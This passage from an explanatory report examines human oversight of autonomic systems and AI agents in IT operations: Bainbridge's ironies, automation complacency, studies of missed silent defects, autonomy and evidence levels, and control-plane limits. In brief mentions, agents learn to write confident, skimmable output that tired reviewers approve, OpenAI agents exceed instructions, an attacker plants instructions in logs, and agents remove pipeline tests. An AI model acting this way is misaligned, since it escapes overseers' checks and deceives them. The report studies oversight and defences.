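| Learning from data | Works if similar faults have happened often enough | Unreliable if nothing similar has happened | Can predict choices that resemble earlier ones |
| Language models | Can use manuals and records of past faults directly | Can reason from documents, code and live measurements | Can explain the options and predict what the owner would say |

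Engineers have long recorded the diagnosis of known faults. Kephart described large databases that match each known symptom with a remedy, and IBM's Log and Trace Analyzer already compared log entries with such a database in 2004. The hard parts were filling and searching the databases. Experts also needed help writing what could be a very large number of rules.

Software that learned from data seemed likely to reduce that work. In one experiment Kephart described, researchers deliberately put many kinds of faults into a network, and the software learned by trial and error which repairs worked, without identifying the fault. However, live systems can't tolerate much trial and error. Kephart also thought engineers would have to narrow a database's hundreds of settings to one or two dozen before software could learn quickly enough.

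Sometimes a quick remedy makes the expertise unnecessary. Restarting a whole application takes between ten seconds and several minutes, but researchers have designed components that can restart in tenths of a second. With restarts that fast, software can restart a suspect component without knowing what is wrong with it. The shop could have restarted each server once an hour to keep the leak from exhausting the server's memory until the programmers came to work, without losing any orders.

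### The case that AI has the diagnostic expertise

To capture expertise, the founders of autonomic computing had to translate it into rules or models. Large language models can use ordinary prose, which removes much of the need for translation. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* that much of the context for running networks and cloud services is in work orders, manuals, handover notes and commit messages (programmers' notes on each code change). The necessary information often exists but is scattered across separate tools under inconsistent names. An AI agent can search these records, query live measurements and revise its plan as evidence comes in. Bilal and colleagues compare this to how an experienced operator works, but say the agent can repeat the process faster.

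This argument is strong when applied to the shop. The programmer who changed the storage format very probably mentioned it in a commit message or the release notes. An agent that read them before planning a rollback would know what the engineer knew, at any hour. If nobody had mentioned the change, the agent could read the code. It could therefore deal with a danger that had never occurred before, which a database of symptoms could not.

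The field studies strengthen the argument. If eight people need two and a half hours to trace a fault, much of the difficulty is that each can see only part of the system. An agent with access to all their tools would not have this problem. No administrator understood a whole system either, so it's unfair to reject an agent because its understanding is incomplete.

Bilal and colleagues searched for research published up to the end of August 2026 and assembled 185 records. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that use tools to look up information and diagnose faults, but the evidence became much less complete as agents moved towards changing the systems themselves. These findings reflect what researchers have tested, and the agents may well be able to do more.

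Bilal and colleagues also list ways an agent's diagnosis can go wrong. The agent may misread a dashboard, rely on outdated evidence, or follow an unclear manual. They argue that agents should work alongside older methods, which trace a fault through a map of the system's dependencies, because the older methods use less computing power and people can follow their reasoning.

Unwritten knowledge is a more serious objection, since a model can't read what nobody recorded. Ryan seems to have known from experience that his database confused two kinds of name. But he also said he could look at the storage devices themselves if he needed to, and an agent with the right access could do the same. Software can often recover an expert's unwritten knowledge about equipment by checking the equipment.

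### Choosing between aims

Business aims are different because there is often no evidence to check them against. Logs and tests can show whether the new release leaks memory, but whether to lose some orders or close the shop depends on what the owner cares about, which the servers don't show. If the owner has entered the wrong value for *a*, the manager will choose the wrong setup however accurately it diagnoses the servers.

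This reply is right, but it covers less than it seems to. As defined, the owner's *a* is mostly a fact about customers, although it looked like a preference. The shop could slow its pages slightly for a random group of customers and measure the lost sales. If 100 milliseconds turned out to cost the shop, say, $1.60 an hour, an owner who wanted only to make money should choose setup B. Software could find that figure more accurately by experiment than the owner could by guessing. But no experiment can establish whether the owner should want only to make money, or should accept a lower profit to use less electricity or to serve customers with slow connections.

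A model might still predict the owner's choice from contracts, old emails and earlier decisions. For minor choices a good prediction would often be enough, and it would be quicker than waking someone. Prediction works less well when the owner has never considered the question, because they may have no settled preference. The owner might also change their mind after seeing the options.

In 2011, ten years after the manifesto, Kephart took a similar position. He endorsed the idea that machines would free people to manage at a higher level, and rejected the idea that they would take over all management tasks and make humans superfluous. He added in his notes that customers didn't want full automation.

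People who manage at a higher level still can't make all their choices in advance, because some conflicts between aims exist only after a fault has created them. Suppose the shop's new release charges customers twice, and restarting the servers doesn't help. At 2 a.m. an agent that has read the release notes works out that a rollback will lose 90 paid orders, while closing the checkout until programmers can fix it at 4 a.m. will turn away 120 customers. The owner wrote a policy that an old checkout is better than none, but wasn't thinking about lost orders. If each loss counts equally, the rollback is better. If losing a paid order is more than a third worse than missing a sale, the checkout should be closed. The agent can supply both figures and perhaps a sensible guess about how the owner would weigh them, but the owner has never said how much worse a lost order is and may not know until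 asked.

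## Whether a supervisor can catch the system's mistakes

An owner on the loop can make that 2 a.m. choice only if they notice that the agent is about to make it. If nobody objects, the agent rolls back the release and the shop loses the 90 orders. The main objection to human-on-the-loop supervision is that someone who only watches may not notice a mistake, understand it or act in time. Psychologists raised it about control rooms and cockpits long before IBM launched autonomic computing.

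### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's contribution both more important and more difficult.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes designers who consider operators unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators still have to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

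A supervisor needs skill to take over, and that skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing back and forth. An expert who has spent a long time watching may have become inexperienced again. Yet people usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than normal. Operators' understanding of the plant also fades, because it comes from trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

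A skilled operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. An engineer woken by an alert about a four-minute rollback has no chance to do the same.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

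A company may install a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better than people do, then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The person can't follow the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it's unclear why that judgement should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

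This last step is weaker for IT systems than it looks. The shop's engineer can know that the storage format has changed without being better than the manager at choosing remedies. Checking can also be easier than deciding, since someone who couldn't have found the memory leak can still see that payments have stopped. The points about skill and attention are harder to answer. Bainbridge drew from them the irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

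### The backup that reports success

The objection reached autonomic computing within a few years of its launch. In 2004 Elizabeth Haubert, in *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System*, asked what administrators would lose if software took over data backups.

An administrator working by hand starts a new log, copies the files, checks that the copy worked, fixes any fault and stores the tape. The work is boring, and people make mistakes. But it teaches them what normal messages look like, so they may sense that something is wrong even when no error appears.

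Haubert then compared three degrees of automation. A simple script that runs the commands prevents typing errors, and the administrator loses no familiarity with the system. If the script also checks the log, the administrator starts to lose that familiarity, especially when a backup finishes but isn't quite right. In the third arrangement, which Haubert considered dangerous, the system makes backups on a schedule and contacts the administrator only about errors. The software can count a backup as successful even if the tape recorded nothing, the software lacked permission to read some files, or somebody gave it the wrong list of what to copy. Nobody finds out until they need the data.

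Haubert reasoned from general research on human performance and didn't measure any administrators, so the analysis shows how familiarity could fade but not how much it does. Software could also check the backups by restoring a sample of files every night and comparing them with the originals, which would expose a blank tape more reliably than anyone's intuition. But if the software chose its sample from the backup list, it would miss anything left off that list. An administrator who knew that the company had bought a new payroll server might notice that the server wasn't listed.

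### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists call it "complacency" when people monitor a system too little and miss failures as a result. Automation bias leads people to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it, or to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for most engineers on call. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by telling a supervisor to be careful or by adding a second supervisor.

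Supervisors tend to get worse at catching a system's mistakes as the system becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

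An engineer with other work to do should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. Checking less often becomes complacency when the checks are too rare given the harm a missed failure could do, and it's hard for the engineer to know where that point is.

### Thirty-six programmers and the silent defects

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the systems' work.

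*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an AI coding agent's mistakes. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

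Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the difference is presumably time spent on the repair.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's view that supervisors need to be able to do the work themselves, and suggests that practice at delegating does not replace that ability.

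Visible failures made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The experiment may overstate how well people catch a system's mistakes, because the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. Someone watching a system that is wrong once in 200 actions has much less reason to look closely. But professional administrators working on systems they know might do better than volunteers with an unfamiliar program.

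### Three catches and twenty needless stops

When mistakes are rare, a supervisor can stop more correct actions than wrong ones. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, 5 of which are wrong, and the supervisor stops 60% of the wrong actions and 2% of the correct ones. The supervisor would stop 3 wrong actions, miss 2, and stop about 20 correct ones.

Only 3 of the 23 stops were justified. A supervisor who investigates each stop will find that the system was right about seven times out of eight, and will probably become slower to stop it. Simply counting the actions handled correctly would encourage this, because the system gets 995 out of 1,000 right on its own but only about 978 are handled correctly with the supervisor.

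But that score treats every error as equally serious. The 3 catches outweigh the 20 needless stops if a wrong action does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless stop. Delaying a server restart may waste a few minutes, while deleting the wrong database could lose a company weeks of work. Supervision can therefore be well worth having even when it feels pointless to the supervisor.

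Improving the system makes that feeling stronger. The table keeps the supervisor's abilities the same and changes only the number of wrong actions.

| Wrong actions per 1,000 | Wrong actions stopped | Sound actions halted | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 3% |

The pace of the work also matters. At the 2,000 actions a day in the earlier example, the system would make one mistake every 2.4 hours on average. Bainbridge thought people could keep an effective watch for only about half an hour. If the mistakes came at random, about four in five watches of that length would contain none.

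The supervisor's trust may not match the system's reliability either. In the experiment described in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on their own performance while the reliability of the automation changed. The starting reliability influenced how much they trusted it, but their trust fell in both groups instead of following the later changes.

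### Wearing down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that people start approving requests without paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. People also do less of the underlying work and lose the judgement they need to evaluate the agent's requests.

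AI agents pose a danger that the automated plants Bainbridge described did not. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents could learn to write that way, which would make their mistakes even harder to spot.

Much of this criticism applies to people in the loop, since they are the ones answering the requests, so it is not an argument for going back from supervision to approving each action.

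The evidence that skills decline also comes largely from people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and from programmers' accounts of their experience. It suggests that delegating work weakens skill, but doesn't establish that overseeing the delegated work weakens it too. An engineer who delegated everything and supervised nothing would presumably lose just as much skill. Bilal and colleagues note that research on AI agents in network and IT operations hasn't yet measured loss of skill or review fatigue over sustained use.

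Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine judge its results, whereas people using an agent are expected to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also think that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

There is some evidence that people can adapt. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though their confidence in the solutions hardly changed. The experiment had no comparison group without this feedback, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

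### The drift from in to on to out

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes people in software security drifting from in the loop to on the loop, and then out of it. Ghanem says this happens because people stop really checking a system that is usually right, and because companies remove approval steps that take longer than the work itself.

The practitioners' guidelines discussed earlier describe the same shift from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as progress, partly because it removes a bottleneck. Both accounts describe the pressure on people to approve less, but they differ on whether the shift stops once people are supervisors.

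Ghanem explains why drift is likely but doesn't measure how many organisations have drifted. Some engineers in Weyns and colleagues' survey planned to supervise only until they were confident. But people can also resist automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Moving people out of the loop can also be right. Ghanem accepts full autonomy for some actions that are harmless, easy to reverse and open to independent checks. The danger is that a company still relies on a supervisor who has stopped supervising. Ghanem suggests comparing how often people override the system with how often it is wrong. If 5 actions in 1,000 are wrong and the supervisor has stopped none of the last 10,000, about 50 wrong actions have probably gone through.

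### Drills and planted mistakes

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge proposed letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend regular work without AI and rotation between tasks. Companies that run large online services already have a related practice called chaos engineering, in which they deliberately introduce faults to find out whether their safeguards work. *The CASE Framework* (2026) points out that the field has accumulated practices like this without a good explanation of why they work or where they will fail.

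Drills can also test the stop control. Ghanem wants organisations to record how long it takes to halt the system during a drill. If a drill shows that the shop's engineer can't stop a rollback in time, more practice is unlikely to help, and the manager should warn the engineer earlier.

Drills keep people able to intervene, but they don't necessarily make them attentive, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Drills also can't cover faults that nobody has imagined. For those, Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses.

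To test a reviewer's attention, Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known errors into an agent's output and treating misses as a signal for a break or retraining. In the calculation above, adding 20 harmless planted errors would raise the number of wrong actions stopped from 3 to 15 and the share of the supervisor's stops that are justified from 13% to 43%. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it. A company could reduce that risk by revealing each planted error soon after the test.

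Supervisors may be better at finding planted errors than real ones. Ghanem proposes a measure that would detect this:

*ρ* = share of all actions that are wrong and get through / (share of actions that are wrong × share of planted errors missed)

If 5 actions in 1,000 are wrong and the supervisor misses 40% of planted errors, we would expect 2 wrong actions per 1,000 to get through. If 4 get through, *ρ*, the ratio of actual to expected misses, is 2, so the supervisor misses the system's own mistakes twice as often as planted ones. This could happen if the system and the supervisor relied on the same misleading information. A value of 1 would mean that the system's and the supervisor's errors were independent.

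To protect that independence, Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and cites research in which such designs reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this too, but acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike such systems. Recording a judgement first is practical for an occasional important decision, but not for someone watching 2,000 actions a day.

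### Explanations that inspire confidence

Explanations seem an obvious way to help a supervisor understand what is happening. A NASA presentation argues that higher degrees of automation bring greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails, and proposes transparency to reduce the problems without giving up the benefits. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence that people are more complacent about a reliable system when nobody has explained its behaviour.

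Experiments with AI agents are less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, the agent displayed a detailed record of its steps. On one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, participants and the agent together got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

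In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. The researchers used these results to design a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it in the third study. The new display cut the time needed to find errors by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's results normally vary), but improved accuracy by only 0.18. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display.

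With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still worrying, particularly since most viewers in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone experiment also accepted a false report that came with an explanation. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A supervisor may therefore need evidence about the result more than an explanation of the agent's reasoning. Before a rollback, for example, the number of paid orders that the old version can't read would be more useful than a paragraph on why rollbacks are normally safe.

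Longer explanations also take longer to read. Bilal and colleagues warn that such explanations make interruptions more disruptive for experienced operators, and that junior operators may be less able to spot an error that looks plausible.

### Fewer decisions and more time

Selective escalation reduces the number of actions the supervisor has to review. Suppose the software sends the supervisor the 100 most doubtful of its 1,000 actions, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones. Nobody reviews the other 900, which include the fifth wrong action. With the same abilities as before, the supervisor stops 2.4 wrong actions and only about 2 sound ones, so more than half of the stops are justified. If the extra time for each case raises the supervisor's catch rate from 60% to 75%, they again stop 3 wrong actions.

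How much work people must review depends on how well the software recognises doubtful cases, which can vary even between similarly accurate systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Slowing the system down gives people more time to catch its mistakes. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make those decisions by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Giving up that efficiency makes most sense for decisions that are rare and hard to undo. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure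 were unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant.

Supervisors have less need to catch a mistake quickly when the action can be reversed. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance a set of reversible actions that software may take without waiting for approval, while people audit a sample afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if it can't wait, the software may not take it. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes these audits would catch more mistakes than approving each action, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

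The prediction may be wrong. Auditors who check a random 50 of the 1,000 actions without making any errors will find an average of 0.25 wrong actions, compared with 3 for the supervisor in the calculation. Auditing does better when the same fault causes many mistakes, because finding one can lead the company to correct them all.

### Checks that don't get tired

If supervisors are poor at watching for rare events, software should do more of it. Bainbridge observed that a computer able to calculate the correct values for a display should also be able to compare them with the real ones and raise an alarm. She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Restarting the shop's servers every hour would hide the memory leak this way. Customers would notice nothing, and the leak could get worse until hourly restarts were no longer enough. The monitoring software should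 therefore report how much the manager is correcting to keep things normal.

A check helps most if it doesn't fail in the same cases as the system. Ghanem cites an experiment in which taking a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Tools that apply fixed tests avoid this problem for the faults they cover. For example, a test could confirm before any rollback that the old checkout can read every paid order, but only if somebody has thought to write it.

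Automatic checks make the whole system safer but don't make the supervisor's remaining work easier. If a check blocked 4 of the 5 wrong actions in the example, it would do better than the supervisor did. The supervisor would then have to find one wrong action among the remaining 996, and only about one in 34 of the supervisor's stops would be justified.

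## How much authority the evidence supports

An autonomic manager that only recommends rollbacks can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, because an engineer reads each recommendation before anything changes. A manager that carries out rollbacks itself needs a better track record. How closely people have to supervise a system therefore depends partly on what they have allowed it to do. In 2026, the software with the most freedom to change live systems is mostly simple and has had that freedom for years.

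### Changes that nobody approves

An autoscaler adds servers when demand rises and removes them when it falls. A common version tries to keep the servers' average processor use near a target that engineers have chosen:

new number of servers = current number × (current use / target use), rounded up

If the online shop has 10 servers running at 90% and the target is 60%, the autoscaler raises the number to 15 without human approval. Engineers also set a maximum, so a faulty reading can't make the autoscaler add a thousand servers.

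Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across groups of machines, handles failures in a similar way. Engineers declare the state they want, such as twelve running copies of the checkout. Programs called controllers then run a MAPE-K loop with very little analysis in it. They keep comparing the declared state with the actual one, and if only eleven copies are running, they start another.

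Engineers had good reasons to accept this automation. They make the important decision themselves when they declare how many copies should run. Each action is small and easy to reverse, and the software can check the result by counting the copies. The actions also happen so often that faults in a badly designed controller soon become apparent.

But a controller can't check whether the declared state is good. If the shop declared twelve copies of the leaking checkout, Kubernetes would keep replacing crashed copies with new ones that had the same leak.

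Engineers rarely watch these controllers at work. They set the policy and deal with the consequences, but they are out of the loop for any particular restart.

### Twenty-two systems built on language models

AI agents are harder to trust than autoscalers because they choose their own steps. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 operations systems that use language models. They classified each system by the most it did in tests without a new human decision, rather than by what its designers hoped it could do.

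| Level | What the system does | What people do | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores or ranks the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | Outside the audit |
| L1, copilot | Finds information, explains and recommends | Choose and carry out every action | 14 |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | Approve the conclusions and make all changes | 6 |
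| L3, supervised operator | Prepares or carries out an action that someone has approved | Approve each action | 0 |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Carries out reversible actions of kinds approved in advance | Set the policy, review exceptions and keep a stop control | 2 |

People are in the loop from L1 to L3, because nothing changes until they act. At L4 they are on the loop if someone is watching.

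The zero at L3 is odd, since many companies say they want this arrangement. This may be because researchers usually test agents on practice systems, where they have no reason to make an agent wait for approval.

Using several agents doesn't raise a system's level. In one L1 system, a panel of specialised agents votes on the cause of a fault. The agents can't look for evidence beyond what they receive, so the result is still advice.

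Zhao and colleagues also graded the evidence for each system from E0 to E4. The table shows the number of systems at each level by the highest grade each system reached.

| Grade | Type of evidence | Advise (L1) | Investigate (L2) | Change systems (L4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | An untested proposal | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| E1 | Tests on public or constructed data, including deliberate faults | 4 | 2 | 1 |
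| E2 | Tests on records of real incidents | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E3 | A user study or a deployment | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| E4 | A comparison in live use that measures recovery and harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that the evidence gets weaker as systems are given more authority. The grades alone don't quite show this, because about half the systems at every level reach E3. But E3 evidence shows only that people use a system. That is fairly reassuring for a copilot, since engineers can ignore bad advice. If a system changes servers by itself, a company needs to know how often it makes things worse, and only E4 evidence can show that.

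The audit covers research that Zhao and colleagues had found by August 2026 and excludes claims that appeared only in marketing. Large technology companies may have internal systems with more authority, and better evidence to support it, than the systems they have published.

### Nissist and the troubleshooting guides

One of the two L4 systems is Nissist, which researchers at Microsoft and Peking University built to help on-call engineers. Microsoft's teams write troubleshooting guides for known problems. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among about 1,000 serious incidents, those with a guide took 60% less time to resolve on average. Some of that difference may arise because the guides cover familiar problems. Many guides were disorganised, incomplete or out of date.

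Nissist uses language models to break the guides and the records of past incidents into small steps. Each step has a purpose, an action, and links from the possible results to what should happen next. For example, if an engineer reports that one service has lost its connection to another, Nissist finds a matching step, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next one, which may come from another team's guide. If it has no tool for an action, it passes the action to the engineer.

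Twenty on-call engineers tested Nissist on five incidents, handling some with it and others by hand. Nissist resolved 77% of the simpler cases and 53% of the hard ones without human help. It cut resolution time by 99% for the simpler cases and 95% for the hard ones.

These results put Nissist at E3. It doesn't reach E4 because five chosen incidents can't show how it would affect a live service over months. The study also didn't measure side effects, so a failed attempt that left the system unchanged would count the same as one that made the outage worse.

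L4 may be too high a ranking. An and colleagues describe the process as semi-automated and consider occasional human intervention necessary for security. The engineer is in the loop whenever Nissist lacks a tool, and on the loop or out of it otherwise. The language models of 2026 are much stronger than those in the study, so a system built today would probably succeed more often.

### STRATUS and the problem of undoing

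In STRATUS, a 2025 system, several agents with read-only access detect and diagnose a fault, and a separate repair agent makes the changes. If a repair leaves the system in a worse state, STRATUS reverses it. The STRATUS paper calls this guarantee "transactional non-regression".

According to Zhao and colleagues, the guarantee depends on three assumptions: nobody else is changing the system at the same time (writer exclusivity), reversing an action restores the earlier state (faithful undo), and the agent can do only a limited amount before a check (bounded risk). STRATUS is rated E1 because its developers tested it only on interactive benchmarks, where they could control these conditions.

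All three are difficult to guarantee in a live service. At the shop, an autoscaler might add servers in the middle of a repair, which would break writer exclusivity. If the rollback loses paid orders, reinstalling the new version won't necessarily recover them, so the undo isn't faithful. The check before and after the repair also has to include orders, because a check limited to whether the servers are running will record the rollback as an improvement.

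Two papers from October 2026 suggest that agents in general are weak at undoing changes. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs each ordinary task with a version in which something goes wrong partway. For example, a change may go through without being confirmed, so the agent has to work out whether to repeat it. On the test set, agents completed the ordinary version in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs, but they recovered from the fault in only 47% of those 2,406. An agent's success at making changes is therefore poor evidence that it can recover when something goes wrong. The remedy may sometimes be simple, though. In a small scripted trial on two of the tasks, adding a query to check whether the change had gone through prevented a needless repeat in all 40 cases.

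*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains why an agent's work is harder to reverse than a database's. A database can undo its own changes because it made all of them. An agent may edit a file, add a database record, alter a setting and call an outside web service in a single task, and these systems keep different records of earlier versions or none at all. The paper reports that nobody has studied how to coordinate rollback across these systems when a single agent has changed them. It proposes labelling every change with the task that caused it. Software could then restore saved versions where they exist and take a compensating action elsewhere, such as refunding a payment.

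### A narrow system with fifteen months of results

Zhao and colleagues found only one system with E4 evidence, Narya, which isn't built on a language model. It predicts failures that would affect virtual machines in a cloud service and takes preventive action. Its developers measured its effect over fifteen months of live use, which included nine experiments.

Narya shows that there can be good evidence for a system that acts without human approval. But it chooses from a short list of actions, and its developers could measure the result automatically. In this respect it is more like an autoscaler than an agent that reads manuals and plans its own repairs. Its record supports letting software take those particular actions, but isn't evidence of what a general-purpose agent would do with access to the same machines.

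### What the benchmarks measure

OpenRCA 2.0 contains 500 cases in which an agent has to trace a fault to its cause. Zhao and colleagues report that agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases, gave a verified path from the cause to the symptoms in 61.5%, and found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%.

Which figure matters depends on the action. An engineer who knows which service is failing can start looking in the right place, and a rollback may need little more than the name of that service and its last good version. A permanent repair requires knowing the full cause. An agent that fixes one of two causes may also make the other harder to find, because some of the symptoms will be gone.

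ORCA-bench gives agents 1,079 on-call tasks on a running system. Agents named causes that didn't exist in up to 40% of cases, and their results on every measure changed when they could read the source code. Written procedures made a large difference in one test, where agents that followed standard procedures located the fault 64% of the time, compared with 36% for agents that planned freely. Scores like these depend on the agent's tools and documents as well as the agent itself, so a company with poor documents shouldn't expect the same results.

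Both benchmarks test diagnosis. Two others, AIOpsLab and ITBench, also let agents act on live practice systems. AIOpsLab covers everything from noticing a fault to repairing it, but researchers introduced its faults on purpose, and these may be cleaner than natural ones. ITBench includes reliability, cost management and compliance, and Zhao and colleagues describe its reported success rates as low.

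Agents will score higher, and some may already have done so since the survey's search ended in August. But even a perfect score on a practice system would be E1 evidence. It would show that an agent can repair the faults researchers thought of, on a system where mistakes do no harm.

### Bounded autonomy in software delivery

Changes to a company's own software usually pass through a delivery pipeline, which builds the code, tests it and releases it. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, May 2026) describes how much authority AI agents have in these pipelines and distinguishes two kinds. Data-plane authority covers work on a particular run, such as repeating a test or writing a fix. Control-plane authority covers changes to the pipeline itself, such as changing who must approve a release or how many errors trigger a rollback.

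One study found that agents had limited authority, mostly over the data plane, and called this "bounded autonomy". Products from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google could write fixes, but a person decided whether to merge them into the main code. None of the systems it examined let an agent alter the control plane without human approval.

The distinction matters because a control-plane change affects every later release. If an agent writes a faulty fix for the shop's checkout, a reviewer or a test may stop it. If the agent removes the test, later faulty fixes may get through. Barnes and colleagues worry that companies could reach this point through small extensions of an agent's permissions. An agent allowed to write fixes might later be allowed to edit the pipeline's instructions and then its release thresholds, and each extension could look reasonable by itself.

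They also observe that safety in these systems comes almost entirely from the surrounding approvals and permissions, because nothing in the agents guarantees good behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond routine instructions, which is a good reason to keep those limits. An attacker might also mislead an agent, even one that is only investigating, by placing instructions in an error message or log.

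Barnes and colleagues didn't attempt a systematic review, and they relied partly on companies' own documents. Some companies may privately allow systems more authority than the published products do.

### What companies say they allow

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. The figure comes from *The State of Autonomous IT Operations*, a survey by Riverbed, which sells network and application monitoring software. The survey covered 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries, according to *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026).

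Hesitating is weaker than refusing, but the other survey answers are consistent with caution. On average, respondents' organisations had automated 19% of their IT operations. Only 21% of respondents expected full autonomy within a year, and 24% said they extensively trusted AI's recommendations with limited human review. Yet 90% wanted to move towards autonomous operations.

*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that most respondents wanted AI to propose the work while people oversaw the key decisions and actions. Only a minority wanted IT that managed itself. Technical specialists favoured supervision more than their managers did, perhaps because they know the systems' weaknesses better or because they want to protect their own role. Of all respondents, 51% said they lacked enough oversight of how their agents performed, which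 Pogorelec sees as a concrete reason to keep a person at the approval step. But a person who doesn't know how often an agent is wrong is also badly placed to approve its actions.

Cisco (2026) reported nearly the opposite. In its survey of 1,396 people, 80% accepted high or full AI autonomy on live networks, and 24% endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight. However, Cisco also reports that all the respondents, including that 24%, wanted approval gates and ways to override the AI, so they probably understood "autonomy" in quite different ways. Both companies also benefit from their findings, because Riverbed sells products for monitoring AI and Cisco sells network equipment for AI to manage.

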